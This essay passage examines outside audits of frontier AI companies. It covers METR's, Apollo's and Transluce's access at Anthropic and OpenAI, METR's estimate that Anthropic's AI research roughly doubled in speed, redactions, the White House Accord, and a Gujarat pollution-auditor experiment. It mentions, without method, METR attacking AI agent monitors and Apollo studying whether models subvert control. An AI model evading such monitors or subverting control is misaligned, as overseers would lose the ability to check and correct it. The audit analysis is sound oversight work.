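Employees may also hold back for fear of retaliation, of breaching their confidentiality agreements, or of lowering the value of their shares. Lawyers may encourage silence because a written finding that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could be used to prove negligence. California's lawsuit has made that worry more realistic for OpenAI. But employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management, which is one of the best reasons to have a reviewer.

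### Whether anyone has completed one

When Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised to commission third-party compliance reviews. Neither appears to have published one by early December 2026. The closest thing is still Anthropic's own October 2024 account of its lapses.

On this evidence, "not verifiable" is a fairer verdict on both promises than "broken", because a company can commission a review and keep the result private, as nuclear plants do with the peer reviews they give one another. Either company could change its verdict by publishing the reviewer's name, the date and the overall result.

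METR, the most active outside reviewer, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them between October 2025 and November 2026. It also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, spending three weeks on each and finding new vulnerabilities both times. None of these is a compliance review. The monitoring exercises come closest because they test whether a safeguard works, but a company can keep its promise to have a monitor even if a skilled attacker can get past it.

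### The access that exists in late 2026

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR employees get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

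Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture on terms that give them less access and weaker rights to publish.

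OpenAI's arrangement is more restricted. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people involved, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

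Two other terms protect Transluce's independence. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those the public can't see. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

An auditor can check whether Altman's promise has been kept. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. This requirement is likely to cause self-censorship,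 which a good review tries to prevent.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He is right. OpenAI has not yet kept the commitment, and it will be fair to call it broken if OpenAI treats the pilot as fulfilling it.

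Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people would examine training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. A dispute over the terms began within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

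Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the disagreement partly because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an assessor can only quietly accept a narrow scope or leave.

The arrangements answer different questions:

| Work | Main question | Does it check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk assessments at Anthropic | How large are the risks? | Only where a finding bears on a threshold |
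| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Only where a finding bears on a threshold |
| METR's attacks on monitoring systems | Does this safeguard work? | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Do models try to escape control? | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Are the company's alignment tests any good? | No |

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz assessed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought the Trust should do so at least next time. These reviews examine the company's reasoning about risk, so Anthropic could pass one without showing that it had followed the rest of its policy.

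### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research is the best test so far of what inside access adds. This matters for compliance because Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research depends on a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

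For the next round, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model and a private version of its August risk report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

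The private version of the August report contained important details missing from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

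| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's measurement from Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measurement using models from all developers | 1.4 |
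| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These rows do not all measure the same thing, but they show why the public wording was misleading. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, while METR's interval runs from 25% below it to 40% above. Nobody could tell from such data whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. "Less than two" was true of the company's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

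METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing from the published findings and the policy's wording that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

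In the first days of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The order of events doesn't prove that METR prompted the announcement, since Anthropic had the same data all along and was legally required to inform investors. Anthropic also based the announcement partly on its expectations for future models.

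An auditor should record the August judgement as "disputed". The policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, and its models were still improving, so a central estimate just below two gave the company good reason to say that the threshold might be met. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution over biological risk with Claude Opus 4. But the estimate did not show that the threshold had been met, and METR itself called an earlier crossing only plausible.

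### What the redactions left out

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got METR's conclusions without that evidence. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers speed up their own work, which is a reasonable motive for withholding them.

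The redactions mainly affect the part of the threshold that concerns cause. Outsiders can still use the published test scores to debate the doubling. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for thinking AI was mostly responsible, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this as a condition of getting any report, but thinks Congress should ask to see the full version.

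The redactions are less harmful because METR was allowed to describe them. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. If Anthropic had been able to redact evidence without readers knowing, the published test scores would have looked like all the evidence.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November reports. The terms it announced in October, which did not apply to those reports, limit redactions to fixed categories. METR's next assessment should show whether that makes much difference. The category for model architecture could still cover much of what METR wants to publish about research.

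Inside access also added data. Mowshowitz points out that METR's scores for unreleased models rule out the argument that Anthropic made one large jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise progressed at the old speed. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. Outsiders could not have learned those scores from the system cards, nor could they have found the private report's sentence about exceeding two there.

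### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments agreed with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) They promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic puts it. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

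The promise to hire an auditor can't be tested until the deadline, when it should be easy to check. The auditors' purpose will be harder to establish, because the words "or evaluators" may allow a company to count people who study its models but never check whether it follows its framework. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI already presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, a claim he thinks is plausibly correct. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards.

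There is one standard for evaluators, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under, so readers can see how much freedom the evaluator had. AEF-1 does not specify what a company must do to pass an audit.

A more basic objection is that companies choose their own auditors and often pay them. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client, and Homewood and colleagues warn that this pressure is greater when auditors have few potential clients. Frontier AI is an extreme case, since the deadline covers six companies. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do, solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that annoys a company may still lose access.

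METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can criticise a company without losing access. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, then got deeper access and used it to criticise the August report. But Anthropic chose METR and could have chosen a more lenient reviewer. Anthropic's tolerance of criticism is also weak evidence of how the other five companies will choose their reviewers.

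### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment that tested what happens when the audited firm no longer controls the auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator in Gujarat, in western India, where the most polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor.

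The study covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

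Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining.

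Passing an audit can be weak evidence of compliance. Of 100 factories under the old system, 41 complied and 93 passed. If the seven that failed were all violators, a factory that passed had a 44% chance of complying (41 out of 93), barely above the 41% chance before the audit. Cutting the 52 false passes by 80% would leave about ten, and a factory that passed would then have roughly an 80% chance of complying (41 out of 51). This calculation is rough because the 80% reduction was an average over several pollutants.

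Emissions from factories in the new system also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

Parts of this would transfer to AI quite easily. A government or an industry body could collect fees from the companies and pay the auditors itself. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the checks without knowing the first team's results. Repeating checks would work well for questions such as whether a report reached the Safety Advisory Group before a certain date, where two honest reviewers should get the same answer.

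Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure chimney smoke, but only a handful of groups can assess a frontier model, and several already work with more than one developer. A body that picked at random from three or four qualified groups would still take the choice away from the company, which is the main purpose of random assignment. It would also need rules on access, or a company could obstruct an auditor it had not wanted.

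Re-checking is less suited to a framework's judgement calls than to measurements of particulates, which an engineer can repeat and compare with a legal limit. Two competent reviewers could study the same evidence about Anthropic's research speed and honestly disagree about whether it had doubled, so a disagreement would not show that either had been lenient. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them an AI scheme could safely leave out.

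The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory after a bad report. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that failed an honest audit would face only whatever action customers, investors or state prosecutors chose to take, based on the part of the result they were allowed to see.
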